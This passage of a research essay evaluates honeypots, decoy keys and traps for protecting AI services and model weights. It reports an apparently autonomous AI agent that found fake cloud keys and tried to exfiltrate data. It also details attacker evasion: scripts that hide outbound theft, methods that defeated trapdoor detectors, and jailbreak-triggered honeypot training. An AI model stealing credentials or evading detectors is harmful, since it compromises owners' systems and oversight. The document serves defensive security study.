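The last step needs no separate connection to the attacker, so a company that watches only for unusual outgoing connections would miss the theft. The script also builds the address of the cloud provider's information service from a number while it runs, so a scanner that searches files for that well-known address would not find it.

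The first version of the script came from a mobile network in Tunisia. Three days later, two rented servers in Germany sent a longer version that kept all of the original and added parts for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for Kubernetes, a system that manages large groups of containers. All three sources gave the same unusual name for their software. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that the sources shared a tool, which one person or several might have used.

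Wiz saw attackers use the same LiteLLM function to install a miner, and their script also returned its output in the description of a fake tool. The two groups may have shared code, or they may have chosen this method independently, since the caller receives the list of tools anyway.

InferD's check for unfamiliar attacks flagged all 601 requests, which made up only 2.5% of its traffic. The requests involved two versions of one program, so they are not 601 separate discoveries.

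### Keys left for thieves to find

Nobody used InferD's planted keys, which were not circulating where thieves would find them. Other researchers have got results within seconds by giving keys directly to the programs that search for them.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes a small group of honeypots run with a colleague. If a visitor requests ".env", a file in which developers often keep passwords, they supply a real AWS key that has no permissions. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets of these keys. Within ten seconds it tried to use them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and chose one of the cheapest models available. Amazon refused all 19 requests, and the alarms went off.

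The same script returned from other addresses over the next few days. It impersonated the web crawlers of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and looked for the settings files of AI coding tools. In six days the honeypots gave out 52 sets of keys. A different group tried some of the keys to check limits on sending email and text messages, which suggests an interest in spam.

On 3 September, a machine in Brussels tried a stolen key ten seconds after the key was issued. The alarm came from Amazon, so it worked even though the machine doesn't appear in the honeypots' own logs. Without a log entry, hrbrmstr could not reconstruct how the machine had obtained the key.

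Clubic reports that a visitor to Amazon's fake MCP server took 348 milliseconds to find the tool that supplied fake cloud keys, and tested the keys within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes, including a request for access to Bedrock and five attempts to remove data. Amazon believes, with moderate confidence, that the visitor was an AI agent working on its own.

These keys succeeded where InferD's failed for two reasons. The thieves' programs already searched for keys where the researchers offered them. The keys that hrbrmstr gave away also triggered an alarm at Amazon, so the thief did not have to return to the honeypot to be detected.

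Public code is another place to leave a decoy key. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers have used ARTEX since August to search GitHub for leaked keys. In one case, the agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. A decoy key on GitHub would probably attract such an agent quickly, along with the harmless scanners that Grafana warns about.

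Build systems, the automated jobs that test and package software, are a quieter place for decoys and often have access to valuable keys. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool from Tracebit, a company that makes decoys, that adds fake AWS and SSH keys at the start of each job. Its developer tested it against the methods of a real campaign that had compromised LiteLLM and several other programs, and found that the fake keys would have raised an alarm. Because the test took place after the campaign, it shows that the tool can detect that kind of theft, but not how often thieves would encounter it.

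InferD could also give a decoy key to the next program that searches for one. The script returned its results as a tool description, so InferD could write a false result containing a planted AWS key without running any of the script. If the attacker tested the key, Amazon would raise an alarm, and InferD's log would show which request had received the key. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

### Why the records are incomplete

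These results describe attackers who search the whole internet for any open AI service. They contain almost no information about someone who wants the weights of one laboratory's unreleased model. Ollure came closest to recording such a theft when 12 addresses sent it 24 requests using Ollama's upload command, which can copy a model to an outside server. None of the requests named a model on Ollure's list, and most appeared to be checking for software flaws.

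Ollure's results don't show that thieves of secret models are rare, because Ollure offered models such as Llama and Mistral, which anyone can download free. A thief looking for a secret model would have no reason to search an anonymous server that advertised public ones, and would be more likely to start with the staff, passwords or suppliers of the laboratory that developed the model.

The type of service also affects who visits it. Most of the models that InferD's visitors requested were small enough to run on home computers, but Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that this is partly because people expect to find small models on an Ollama server. Visitors also differ between locations. About 65% of Ollure's visitors contacted only one of its four servers and only 8% contacted all four, so a researcher with a single honeypot would miss many of them.

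Researchers also distort each other's results. Many of InferD's visitors belonged to known scanning services, which may count honeypots as real servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that more than half of the open Ollama hosts in its data were on one of Amazon's networks. It identified some as possible honeypots because they ran an unlikely number of different services.

Several of the largest totals come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. GreyNoise sells information about hostile addresses, Pillar's report ends by describing its products, and Zenity turns what its decoys record into detection rules for customers. Their findings may still be accurate, and the academic deployments recorded many of the same probes. But these companies benefit if readers take scans for attacks, and most of GreyNoise's "attack sessions" were greetings and simple questions.

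Zenity's interpretation of the scans it recorded is also open to question. It accepts that none of the requests is a complete attack, but argues that their volume and the absence of verified intent suggest a malicious campaign. The absence of verified intent doesn't support that conclusion, because it only means that the motive is unknown. Zenity adds that security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. This is stronger evidence, although an address can be flagged just for scanning many machines.

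Elzer and colleagues have published their data with the addresses disguised, so anyone can count Ollure's visitors again using a different definition of an attack. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe their deployment as a test of InferD and do not estimate how common any attack is across the internet.

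## The case for traps against copying a model through its answers

Fake AI services don't catch a thief who trains a copy of a model on its answers (model extraction), because the thief gets those answers through an ordinary account with the real service. Some researchers therefore put the trap in the real model or in its answers.

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, argue that other defences act too late or harm customers. A watermark in the answers can only prove the copying after it has happened. Adding noise to the answers makes the service worse for everybody, whereas a good trap would harm only the thief.

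A trap against copying a model through its answers is harder to build than a decoy file on a private network, because legitimate customers use a commercial model all day. The owner has to tell a thief's questions from those of customers, or hide the trap in answers that everyone receives.

### Trapdoors in image classifiers

The first traps of this kind were meant to detect adversarial examples rather than model copying. An adversarial example is a picture with changes, usually too small for a person to notice, that make an image classifier choose the wrong category. Attackers typically find these changes by adjusting the pixels step by step in the direction that makes the wrong category more likely. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) planted a weakness, which they call a trapdoor, where this search would find it first.

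For a model that recognises traffic signs, it works as follows:

1. The owner chooses a faint pattern, such as a small square of random noise, to protect the category "stop sign".
2. The owner adds the pattern to some training pictures of other signs and labels them all "stop sign". The trained model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but it calls anything with the pattern a stop sign.
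3. The owner runs many pictures with the pattern through the model and averages the numbers they produce in one of its last layers. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
4. An attacker looks for a way to make the model mistake another sign for a stop sign. The search ends at the trapdoor because it is the easiest route.
5. The attacker's picture produces numbers close to the signature, so the service flags it.

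The team tested trapdoors against six attack methods on pictures of handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces. With a trapdoor for every category, the service caught at least 94% of the attacks when it was set to flag 5% of ordinary pictures by mistake. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1.04%, even in the face model, which had 1,283 trapdoors.

*HoneyModels*, a 2021 paper by Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, instead uses a secret key to determine which pixels carry a watermark and how to change them. It puts the watermark on 30% of the training pictures and gives those pictures wrong labels, so that an attacker's search would tend to reproduce the watermark. A detector then checks the chosen pixels in every picture the service receives.

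On handwritten digits, the detector caught 54.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 14.1% of honest pictures. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, it caught 50.5% and wrongly flagged 37.8%, which is not much better than guessing. The paper's summary gives 69.5% as the share of attackers revealed, but its table of results shows that this is the detector's overall accuracy on the digits, which also counts the honest pictures it passed. Abdou and colleagues list a test against attackers who adapt to the defence among their contributions, but report no results from one.

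### How attackers avoided the trapdoors

Nicholas Carlini broke the original trapdoor defence in two and a half hours. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) explains that the attacker has two aims: to make the model choose the wrong category, and to keep the numbers inside it from resembling the trapdoor's signature. His simplest attack combined both aims in a single score and reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than random guessing.

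With a single score, progress towards one aim often undoes progress towards the other, so Carlini's improved attack works on one aim at a time. While the model still gives the right category, the attack pushes it towards a wrong one, but only in directions that leave the resemblance to the signature unchanged. Once the category is wrong, the attack reduces the resemblance. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, and it caught none of the attacks even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary pictures.

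An attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it. Ordinary attacks end at the trapdoor, so the attacker can make many of them and average the numbers they produce, much as the owner did. The same approach might expose a HoneyModels watermark, because the watermark always occupies the same pixels.

Shan and colleagues worked with Carlini before publishing the final version of their paper in 2020, and they reported the break in that version. They also tried a remedy in which the detector compares only a random 5% of the numbers and the owner can change the selection at any time. On handwritten digits, this reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to 40%.

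Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) defeated this remedy in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, using a refined form of Carlini's method against a randomised version on CIFAR10. When the detector flagged 5% of honest pictures, every attack succeeded, compared with the 2% success rate originally reported. More than 90% still succeeded when it flagged half of all honest pictures, a rate that would make the service useless.

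These attackers had the model's weights. Customers of a commercial service don't, so trapdoors may work better against them. However, an attacker without the weights could first copy the model through its answers and prepare attacks on the copy. Shan and colleagues tried a simple version of this and found that the copy had inherited the trapdoor, so they still caught more than 95% of the attacks prepared on it. They did not test Carlini's method on a copy.

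### A backdoor that passes to the copy

This kind of inheritance can also be used against model extraction. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives every copy a backdoor, a hidden response to a pattern that only the owner knows. The owner can't add the pattern to the thief's pictures, because the thief chooses them. But image classifiers are generally vulnerable to patterns that push almost any picture towards one category, so the owner only has to ensure that the copy becomes vulnerable to a pattern the owner knows.

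HoneypotNet does this by replacing the model's last layer, which gives each category a probability. It tunes the new layer by repeating three steps 30 times:

1. It trains a small stand-in for the thief's copy on the new layer's answers to ordinary pictures.
2. It adjusts a small square pattern until the pattern pushes the stand-in towards a chosen category.
3. It adjusts the layer to give nearly the original answers to ordinary pictures, but the chosen category for pictures with the pattern.

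The probabilities for ordinary pictures then carry traces of the weakness, and a copy trained on those probabilities learns it. To test a suspect model, the owner adds the pattern to pictures from other categories. If the model puts more than, say, 10% of them in the chosen category, it is probably a copy.

Wang and colleagues protected models trained on four image datasets and copied each with five published methods. Each simulated thief sent the protected model 30,000 pictures from ImageNet. The table gives the results for KnockoffNets, one of the five methods. Backdoor success is how often the pattern made the copy choose the owner's category.

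| Dataset | Copy's accuracy without the trap | Copy's accuracy with the trap | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 categories) | 83.0% | 82.3% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR100 (100 categories) | 52.7% | 50.6% | 85.7% |
| CUBS200 (200 kinds of bird) | 61.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% |
| Caltech256 (everyday objects) | 73.3% | 69.0% | 79.1% |

Across all five methods, backdoor success ranged from 57% to 92%. In the ownership test, copies of protected models assigned 52–93% of the pictures to the chosen category. Copies of unprotected models assigned at most 2% to it, so the test is unlikely to implicate an innocent developer. For the rival defence, DVBW, which marks a dataset with a backdoor, the figure stayed below 4%.

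The backdoor also survived when the thief used a different type of network, and its success rate never fell below 51%. One program for detecting backdoors and one for removing them both failed, although the team tested them only on CIFAR10.

As the table shows, the thief still gets a copy that works nearly as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the owner could use the pattern to make the copy fail, which they call "attack as defense". But the copy would fail only on pictures that contain the pattern, so the thief's customers would normally notice nothing. The third step also trains the owner's service to respond to the pattern. If the owner revealed the pattern as evidence in court, anyone could use it against the service until the owner tuned a new layer.

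It is less clear how HoneypotNet affects honest users. Wang and colleagues say it preserves the service's performance, but their main results give accuracy figures only for the copies. They show the protected service's own accuracy only in a graph for CIFAR10.

### Leading a thief to useless facts

HoneypotNet was designed for models that choose from a fixed list of categories. Dai and Dong's defence, Knowledge Trap, is for language models and is meant to waste the limited number of questions a thief can ask. It is mainly aimed at a program that picks out the names and technical terms in each answer, then asks about the ones the thief's copy is weakest on. Knowledge Trap gives this program terms that yield nothing useful when it asks about them.

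The owner prepares 1,500 topics for each field that are factual but of little practical value. The medical topics include humoral pathology, the old theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes disease, as well as marginal classification systems and obscure procedures. Dai and Dong used a language model to generate 4,230 candidate medical topics, removed those that overlapped with the terms in medical exam questions, and trained a small model on 50 questions and answers about each remaining topic. They kept a topic only if training on it raised the small model's exam score by no more than two percentage points.

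When the service suspects a thief, it answers the question normally and adds a sentence that mentions one of these topics. If the thief's program asks about that topic, the service gives a true answer that mentions three more. In one test with 200 questions, over 90% of the questions the program asked after the service detected it were about the prepared topics.

Dai and Dong used GPT-4.1 as the protected model and a Llama model with eight billion weights as the copy. After 500 questions, they measured how often the two models gave the same answers, which they call agreement, on five sets of test questions in medicine, finance and law.

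| Defence | Average agreement | Reported harm to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| PRADA, which looks for unusual series of questions | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| DRW, a watermark in the answers | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| Noise added to the answers | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| HoneypotNet | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Knowledge Trap | 37.8% | 0.0% |

Knowledge Trap did best, but two of its rivals were at a disadvantage. The watermark is meant to prove copying rather than prevent it, and HoneypotNet was built for images. The comparison also leaves out the Llama model's score before any copying, so it doesn't show how much of the thief's gain the trap prevented.

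The evidence is clearer that the trap makes the thief ask more questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the thief reached 62.3% agreement after asking an unprotected model 500 questions. With the trap, agreement was 54.1% after 500 questions and only 57.2% after 1,000, so this thief would need more than twice as many questions to do as well. The trap's advantage shrank from 11.3 points at 1,000 questions to 8.1 at 2,000 because the program was running out of prepared topics. If a thief asked a million questions, 1,500 topics would cover at most 0.15% of them, unless the program repeated itself.

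The trap also depends heavily on how the thief chooses questions:

| Thief's method, with 500 questions on MedQA | Fall in agreement, in percentage points | Share of questions wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Follows up terms in the answers | 7.8 | 75.5% |
| Picks the most informative questions from a prepared collection | 4.4 | 29.8% |
| Works through a fixed list | 2.7 | 20.0% |
| Writes questions suited to its copy's weak points | 2.6 | 15.5% |
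| Imitates ordinary questions in the field | 0.9 | 7.7% |

The last result varied by 1.1 points between runs, so the trap may have had no effect. This is a serious gap, because a thief who wants a copy that can do ordinary medical work has good reason to ask ordinary medical questions. The trap did almost as badly when the thief who follows up terms spread the 500 questions over 20 sessions, with agreement falling by 1.1 points and a variation of 1.4.

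### The suspicion score

Knowledge Trap decides whom to suspect by adding up points for each question:

score = 0.20 + 0.15 (if the question has at least eight tokens) + 0.15 (if it contains a word such as "define", "explain" or "which") + the smaller of 0.35 and 0.7 × *n*/*B*

Here *n* is the number of questions so far in the session and *B* is the total number the thief can ask, set at 500 in the main tests. A real service would have to guess this total. The service starts adding its misleading sentences when the score passes 0.6.

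A long question containing "explain" scores 0.50 before the last term. For the score to pass 0.6, the last term must exceed 0.10, which takes 72 questions. Yet Dai and Dong report that they detected the thief at the fifth step. They also give the thief an average score of 0.86, although the formula's highest possible score is 0.85. The published formula therefore doesn't seem to have produced their results.

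The test for harm to customers has a related problem. Dai and Dong ran 8,242 honest questions through the detector, and it flagged none. But if it scored each question separately, no score could have gone much above 0.50, so it could not have flagged any. They also simulated honest sessions of 50 questions, where the highest possible score is 0.57. A student who asks 100 questions in one session could pass the 0.6 threshold from the 72nd question onwards. Dai and Dong also report no false alarms for simulated students of this kind, but they don't test any real ones.

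There is also little room to adjust the threshold. At 0.5, the detector flagged 1.3% of the simulated honest sessions. At 0.7, the copy's agreement on MedQA was 63.7%, slightly higher than with no defence.

A false alarm does little harm, however, because the customer still gets the normal answer, followed by a true but irrelevant sentence. This is an advantage over defences that block customers or give them wrong answers.

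### Useless answers when safeguards fail

Another trap does use wrong answers, but it targets people who try to get past a model's safeguards. A model tricked into helping with something harmful normally gives its best answer. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,000 nonsensical answers to harmful requests. They trained the model to slightly prefer these to useful answers when its safeguards fail.

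In one example, a user asks how to write hate mail to a public figure, and the model outputs advice to fold the letter into a paper aeroplane and whisper the figure's name three times. Four automatic judges rated the answer harmful, but a human did not. An attacker who uses such a judge to look for successful prompts might therefore stop at one that produces nonsense.

Pandey and colleagues tested the training on three models with 8 to 14 billion weights. For one of them, Qwen3 8B, they report that human reviewers found the answers harder to act on and often nonsensical.

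The model may give an honest user nonsense too. A toxicologist with a legitimate question about a poison can look elsewhere if the model refuses, but may not notice a confident wrong answer. Advice about paper aeroplanes is easy to recognise as nonsense. More plausible errors would fool more attackers, but they would also be more dangerous to everyone else. Knowledge Trap avoids this problem because all its answers are true.

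### Honest customers and real thieves

False alarms are a bigger problem for trapdoors, since a service would presumably reject the pictures it flags. Suppose a service classifies a million pictures a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. At the setting Shan and colleagues used, it would catch about 940 attacks but also reject about 50,000 legitimate pictures, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real attacks.

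HoneypotNet raises no alarms during ordinary use, but a thief may be able to weaken it by also training the copy on data from other sources. In the tests, each copy learned only from the protected service's answers. A real thief could add pictures correctly labelled by people, or answers from competing services, so that traces of the backdoor make up less of what the copy learns. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so it is unknown how much mixing the backdoor can survive.

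Thieves can also discard answers they suspect are misleading. Dai and Dong simulated a thief who discarded answers that seemed irrelevant to the field, but the copy got worse because the filter also removed good answers. The thief would do better to judge each answer by its relevance to the task the copy is meant to perform. For example, an answer about humoral pathology is relevant to medicine but won't help anyone treat a patient.

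In all these extraction tests, the inventors of the defences ran the attacks themselves. Their attack programs used published methods or variations on them and sent between 100 and 30,000 questions or pictures. Trapdoors also did well in their inventors' own tests, but did poorly when an outsider spent an afternoon attacking them.

Even a backdoor that survives such attacks is useful only if the owner can question the suspect model, as with markers in training data.

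## The case for putting other protections first

A decoy can reveal a thief, mislead one or help to trace what was taken, but it does not make the real model harder to steal. Sceptics conclude that AI developers should first work on keeping intruders away from their models and limiting how much they could steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, recommends honeypots but adds that "many experts believe them to be ineffective", without naming the experts or giving their reasons.

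Named critics have mostly objected to particular kinds of decoy, as Jahn did with content mazes and Meer with elaborate deception. Broader scepticism is mostly implicit in the order in which security frameworks rank protections.

### Decoys in the main security frameworks

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted protections for model weights into five levels. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker and includes all the protections from the levels below. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model.

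| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protections | Decoys added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Login with a second factor, access controls | None |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Tracking of every copy of the weights, responders on call at all hours | None |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and dishonest employees | No direct reading of the weights, two people to approve sensitive code | Honeypots |
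| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data | Canary traps, for research secrets |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | None |

Honeypots are one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at level 3. Its example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the files. RAND generally advises organisations to have one level's measures working well before they invest in the next. A developer following this order would track its real weights and arrange round-the-clock security cover before planting a fake. This supports the sceptics' view that honeypots should come later, but not leaving them out altogether, because RAND recommends them for any developer that wants to withstand a crime syndicate.

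In a canary trap, the author of a secret document gives each reader a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Five details with two possible versions each make 32 different copies, enough for a team of 30. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list such traps under "deliberate misinformation". Differences in wording alone disappear when someone retells the contents in conversation. Differences in substance, such as a changed number, may survive retelling, but most of the team is then working from wrong information, a problem that an ordinary decoy avoids.

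*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is less informative about priorities. It sets out draft requirements for level 5 and includes no control on decoys, misdirection or tainting (planting data that will show if somebody has taken it). However, the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. A decoy takes hours or days to prepare, so its absence doesn't suggest that the drafters rejected it.

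The draft adapts SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalogue of security measures, which does have controls for all three. Organisations choose from the catalogue according to their needs, so a control's inclusion shows that NIST considers it a legitimate option, but not that it should come before others.

### Limits that work without an alarm

The sceptics' best example is a limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The hypothetical intruder copied 140 gigabytes of fake weights in 19 minutes. A decoy could have protected the real weights only if the intruder had touched it first, the alarm had worked and somebody had cut off access in time.

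RAND gives the example of a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending out 140 gigabytes of model weights would take 40 years. A thief who first compressed each weight from 16 bits to four, which usually leaves a usable model, would still need 10 years. Thiergart and colleagues make a limit of this kind the main defence of the weights at level 5, because a physical limit prevents their theft "even if attempts go undetected".

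How well this works depends on the limit. At level 4, RAND suggests that the amount of data allowed out each year be no more than about 5% of the weights' size, so that stealing a full copy would take 20 years. But RAND advises developers to assume that a thief may need only a tenth of the full volume or less, because compression may improve and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. Stealing a tenth would take two years.

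A looser limit lets an intruder steal the weights sooner. In another of RAND's examples, up to 50 approved researcher accounts can each take out one gigabyte a month. An intruder with one account would need more than eight years to remove a tenth of the weights of a one-terabyte model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 would need two months. With such a limit, the developer still has to detect the intruder, and a decoy is one way to do so. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open and also require monitoring.

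The experts were divided over these limits too. Some told RAND that the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. RAND's level 3 allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network and 20 to make copies. Some experts wanted a total in the low tens, while others saw no need to cut it that far. Developers therefore face disagreement about prevention as well as about decoys.

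A limit on data also does not protect small pieces of information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a valuable research idea can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Their main protection is compartmentalisation, which means that each person knows only the secrets their work requires. Like a data limit, it reduces the loss from a theft that nobody detects.

Decoys don't meet RAND's definition of a layer of defence, though supporters often call them an added layer. Level 3 requires two independent layers, each of which should still protect the weights if the other fails completely. A decoy can't stop an intruder, but it can reveal that a layer has failed. Without a decoy, an intruder who quietly got past the first layer could spend months on the second while the developer believed that both were intact. RAND makes a similar case for honeypots. No system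 is completely secure, and honeypots improve the chance of responding before the harm is irreversible.

Honeypots are also available sooner. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach security level 5, and the task force behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Meer's argument that a company can put out canaries while it waits for larger projects is strongest when the larger project is years away.

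### Intruders who never meet a decoy

RAND tells defenders at level 3 to assume that an attacker may be an employee or have studied the system longer than the people who built it. Such an attacker has little need to search. The routes and protections in the table come from the two RAND reports, and the middle column follows from how decoys work.

| Route to the secret | Would a fake file or key reveal it? | More direct protection |
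|---|---|---|
| Logging in with a stolen password and searching the network | Yes, if the search reaches the decoy | Physical security keys for login, narrow permissions |
| Misusing a job that involves the real weights | Only if the employee looks elsewhere | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| Copying a model through its answers | No | Limits on questions, blocking of suspicious accounts |
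| Removing a storage drive | No | Guards, encryption |
| Getting a researcher to talk | No, though a canary trap might trace the leak | Compartments, staff training |

Decoys are useful mainly against the first route, which is a common way to break in. But the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most worried about the last route, at least for research ideas.

Good access controls also weaken the main argument for decoys, which is that they raise few false alarms. Under RAND's security level 3, staff can use a model's weights only through approved software. Nobody then has a legitimate reason to open the file directly, so an alarm on the real file should raise almost as few false alarms as one on a decoy. It would also catch an intruder who already knew where the real weights were.

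A fake copy stored next to weights that are locked down in this way adds little. A decoy is more useful earlier on the intruder's route. A fake key in a notebook can raise the alarm while the intruder is still looking for the weights. A false memo can protect a shared drive where alarms on the real documents would be useless because staff open them all day.

Strict security can also make a decoy less believable. If a laboratory keeps its weights in a few guarded locations, an intruder may wonder why a copy is on an open server. The same decoy would look natural in a less orderly laboratory, since stray copies are among the weaknesses RAND warns about.

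Some decoys don't work on a fully isolated network. The network proposed by Thiergart and colleagues has no outside connection, so a canary token couldn't send an alert to its owner, and an intruder couldn't try a fake AWS key until they had taken it out of the building. The machines that hold the weights would run only approved, signed code, so NVIDIA's beacon couldn't run on them, and they would have no notebooks to hide a key in. Alarms would have to come from the network's own access logs.

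### Who answers the alarm

An alert at 01:20 is useful only if somebody reads it. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time jobs before holidays and illness. This is a serious objection for a company without such cover, but decoys aren't the only reason to have it. RAND requires a qualified team on call day and night at level 2, before it calls for any honeypots, and allows the company to use an outside firm. A few rarely triggered decoys add little to that team's work.

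A small company that follows the levels strictly could wait too long to set up decoys. At level 3, RAND asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. A company with 100 employees would need nearly a quarter of its staff on that team, so it may never complete the level. The company could still plant ten fake keys in an afternoon and send the alerts to whoever is already on call.

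The objection that other protections should come first is much stronger against labor-intensive forms of deception. A honeypot run by a live model, or a system that surrounds every document with convincing fakes, needs skilled people who could otherwise fix permissions or remove stray copies of the weights. A developer that doesn't know where all its real copies are would gain more from finding them.

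### Which AI developers use decoys

Some large technology companies discuss decoys openly. Amazon, which also develops AI models, publishes findings from its MadPot network. But MadPot monitors the internet for attacks, and its results don't show how Amazon protects its own model weights. NVIDIA recommended canary models but did not report deploying any.

Public statements are a poor guide to whether laboratories use honeypots. RAND advises that most employees should neither know about an organisation's honeypots nor be able to look them up, so a laboratory that follows this advice has good reason not to disclose them publicly. Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which does not mention decoys. That omission is not evidence about either company's practice, since contributors, according to the draft, do not necessarily endorse all of it.

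### Upkeep and accidents

NVIDIA's claim that canaries need almost no maintenance is fair for a single file, but less so for a collection that has to match a changing organisation. The decoy "heron-2-preview" looks valuable while the real heron 2 is unreleased, but worthless a year after the release. When the laboratory changes storage systems, it may move the decoy without its alert.

Neither a broken decoy nor an undisturbed one produces alerts, so somebody has to trigger each decoy from time to time to check that it works. Testing 50 decoys four times a year, at 15 minutes a test, takes 50 hours a year. This is little work for a large laboratory, but the owner has to assign it to somebody, who needs to know where the decoys are.

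Time is also lost when staff open decoys by mistake, and their software may open them more often than they do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with broad access can show employees information they aren't cleared to see. Such an assistant might also read a false research memo while indexing a shared drive, set off the alarm and later repeat the memo's contents to a researcher as fact. Blocking the assistant's account from opening the memo, as with training jobs, would keep the memo out of its answers but wouldn't stop the alarms if it kept trying to open the file.

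Carelessness with a fake server is more dangerous. The poorly secured machine in RAND's example would attract an intruder, but if it shared a network with real systems, the intruder could use it to attack them. If it could reach the internet, the intruder could use it to attack other people, and the owner would have to explain why they had left it open on purpose. A firewall rule like the one in InferD can reduce this risk, but it makes the fake less convincing. A fake key or an alarm on a file avoids the risk because neither gives the intruder a machine to use.

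### Entrapment, privacy and code on a thief's computer

Entrapment is probably the weakest legal objection. In American criminal law, it is a defence when government agents induce someone to commit a crime that the person wasn't already inclined to commit. A private company that leaves a fake file on its own network is not part of the government and hasn't persuaded anyone to steal it. The objection is stronger if the police direct the operation.

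Tempting employees raises an ethical problem even when it is lawful. RAND's level 4 includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, and a decoy can easily become one. A file called "Salaries, all staff" would attract many people who would never steal a model. An AWS key that no one's work requires is fairer bait, because reading it is harmless and only trying to use it sets off the alarm.

Privacy law is harder to generalise about. A company that records which employee opened a decoy is monitoring its staff, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether monitoring is feasible in states with strict rules, such as California and Illinois. A public honeypot also collects information about strangers. European law can treat an IP address as personal data, and some visitors are innocent, like the programmer whose coding assistant sent private files to a honeypot. An operator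 can reduce the harm by deleting such material promptly. It can also disguise IP addresses before publishing, as Elzer and colleagues did.

A beacon that runs on the thief's computer carries the greatest legal risk. Laws against unauthorised computer access generally make no exception for victims of theft. The owner could argue that the thief chose to load the file and that looking up a hostname does no damage. That argument is much weaker if the code also collects details about the machine, as NVIDIA suggested it could, especially since thieves often work from hijacked computers. An alert from Amazon about a fake key gives a similar warning without running anything on the thief's machine.

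Data designed to spoil a stolen copy, like AURA's false facts, can also hurt people who had no part in the theft. If the stolen data linked drugs to diseases and the thief used it to run a medical advice service, patients would get wrong answers. A hospital or drug company would do better to use a marker, which doesn't make the stolen data dangerous.

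## Do intruders touch decoys? Tests on conventional networks and what differs for AI

A decoy raises an alarm only if an intruder touches it. The experts who told RAND that honeypots are ineffective may doubt that intruders touch them often enough. Experiments on ordinary computer networks suggest that most intruders touch decoys, but a thief who wants one particular model may search very differently.

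### The chance of an alarm

Suppose that a share *f* of the items an intruder might open are decoys. The intruder picks *k* items at random and opens each one unless they recognise it as a decoy, which happens with probability *r*. Then:

chance of an alarm ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *r*))^*k*

The chance that a single pick sets off an alarm is *f*(1 − *r*), so the chance that none of the *k* picks does is (1 − *f*(1 − *r*)) raised to the power *k*.

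For example, a shared folder contains 45 files, five of them decoys, and an intruder picks six. If the intruder can't recognise decoys, the chance of an alarm is about 51%. If they recognise 80% of decoys, the chance falls to about 13%. To get back to 51%, the defender would need 50 decoys alongside the 40 real files.

The formula assumes that opening a decoy always raises an alarm. It also allows the intruder to pick the same file twice, but ruling out repeats only raises the result from 51% to 53%. Two other assumptions matter more.

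The first is that the intruder picks at random. An intruder who already knows which file is the right one opens only that file and sets off no alarm, however many decoys surround it. Attractive decoys make an alarm more likely. If each decoy is three times as likely to be picked as a real file, the chance of an alarm rises from 51% to 85%.

The formula also assumes that the intruder judges each decoy separately. Suppose an intruder picks 100 files from a much larger collection with the same share of decoys. If they have an 80% chance of recognising each decoy, the chance of an alarm is still 89%. But if all the decoys share a flaw that 80% of intruders know about and use to avoid every decoy, the chance of an alarm is only 20%.

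A few decoys scattered at random through a large collection of files are unlikely to catch an intruder. If five of 5,000 files are decoys, an intruder who opens 100 at random has about a 10% chance of opening one, even if they can't tell decoys from real files. Defenders therefore have to put decoys where intruders will look. InferD's planted keys caught nobody because they weren't in such places.

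### Three testers on a working network

The best evidence about how intruders choose comes from American experiments with professional testers, who normally break into networks to help their owners improve security. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reviews these experiments. Ferguson-Walter leads deception research at the US National Security Agency, so she has a stake in the subject, though not a commercial one.

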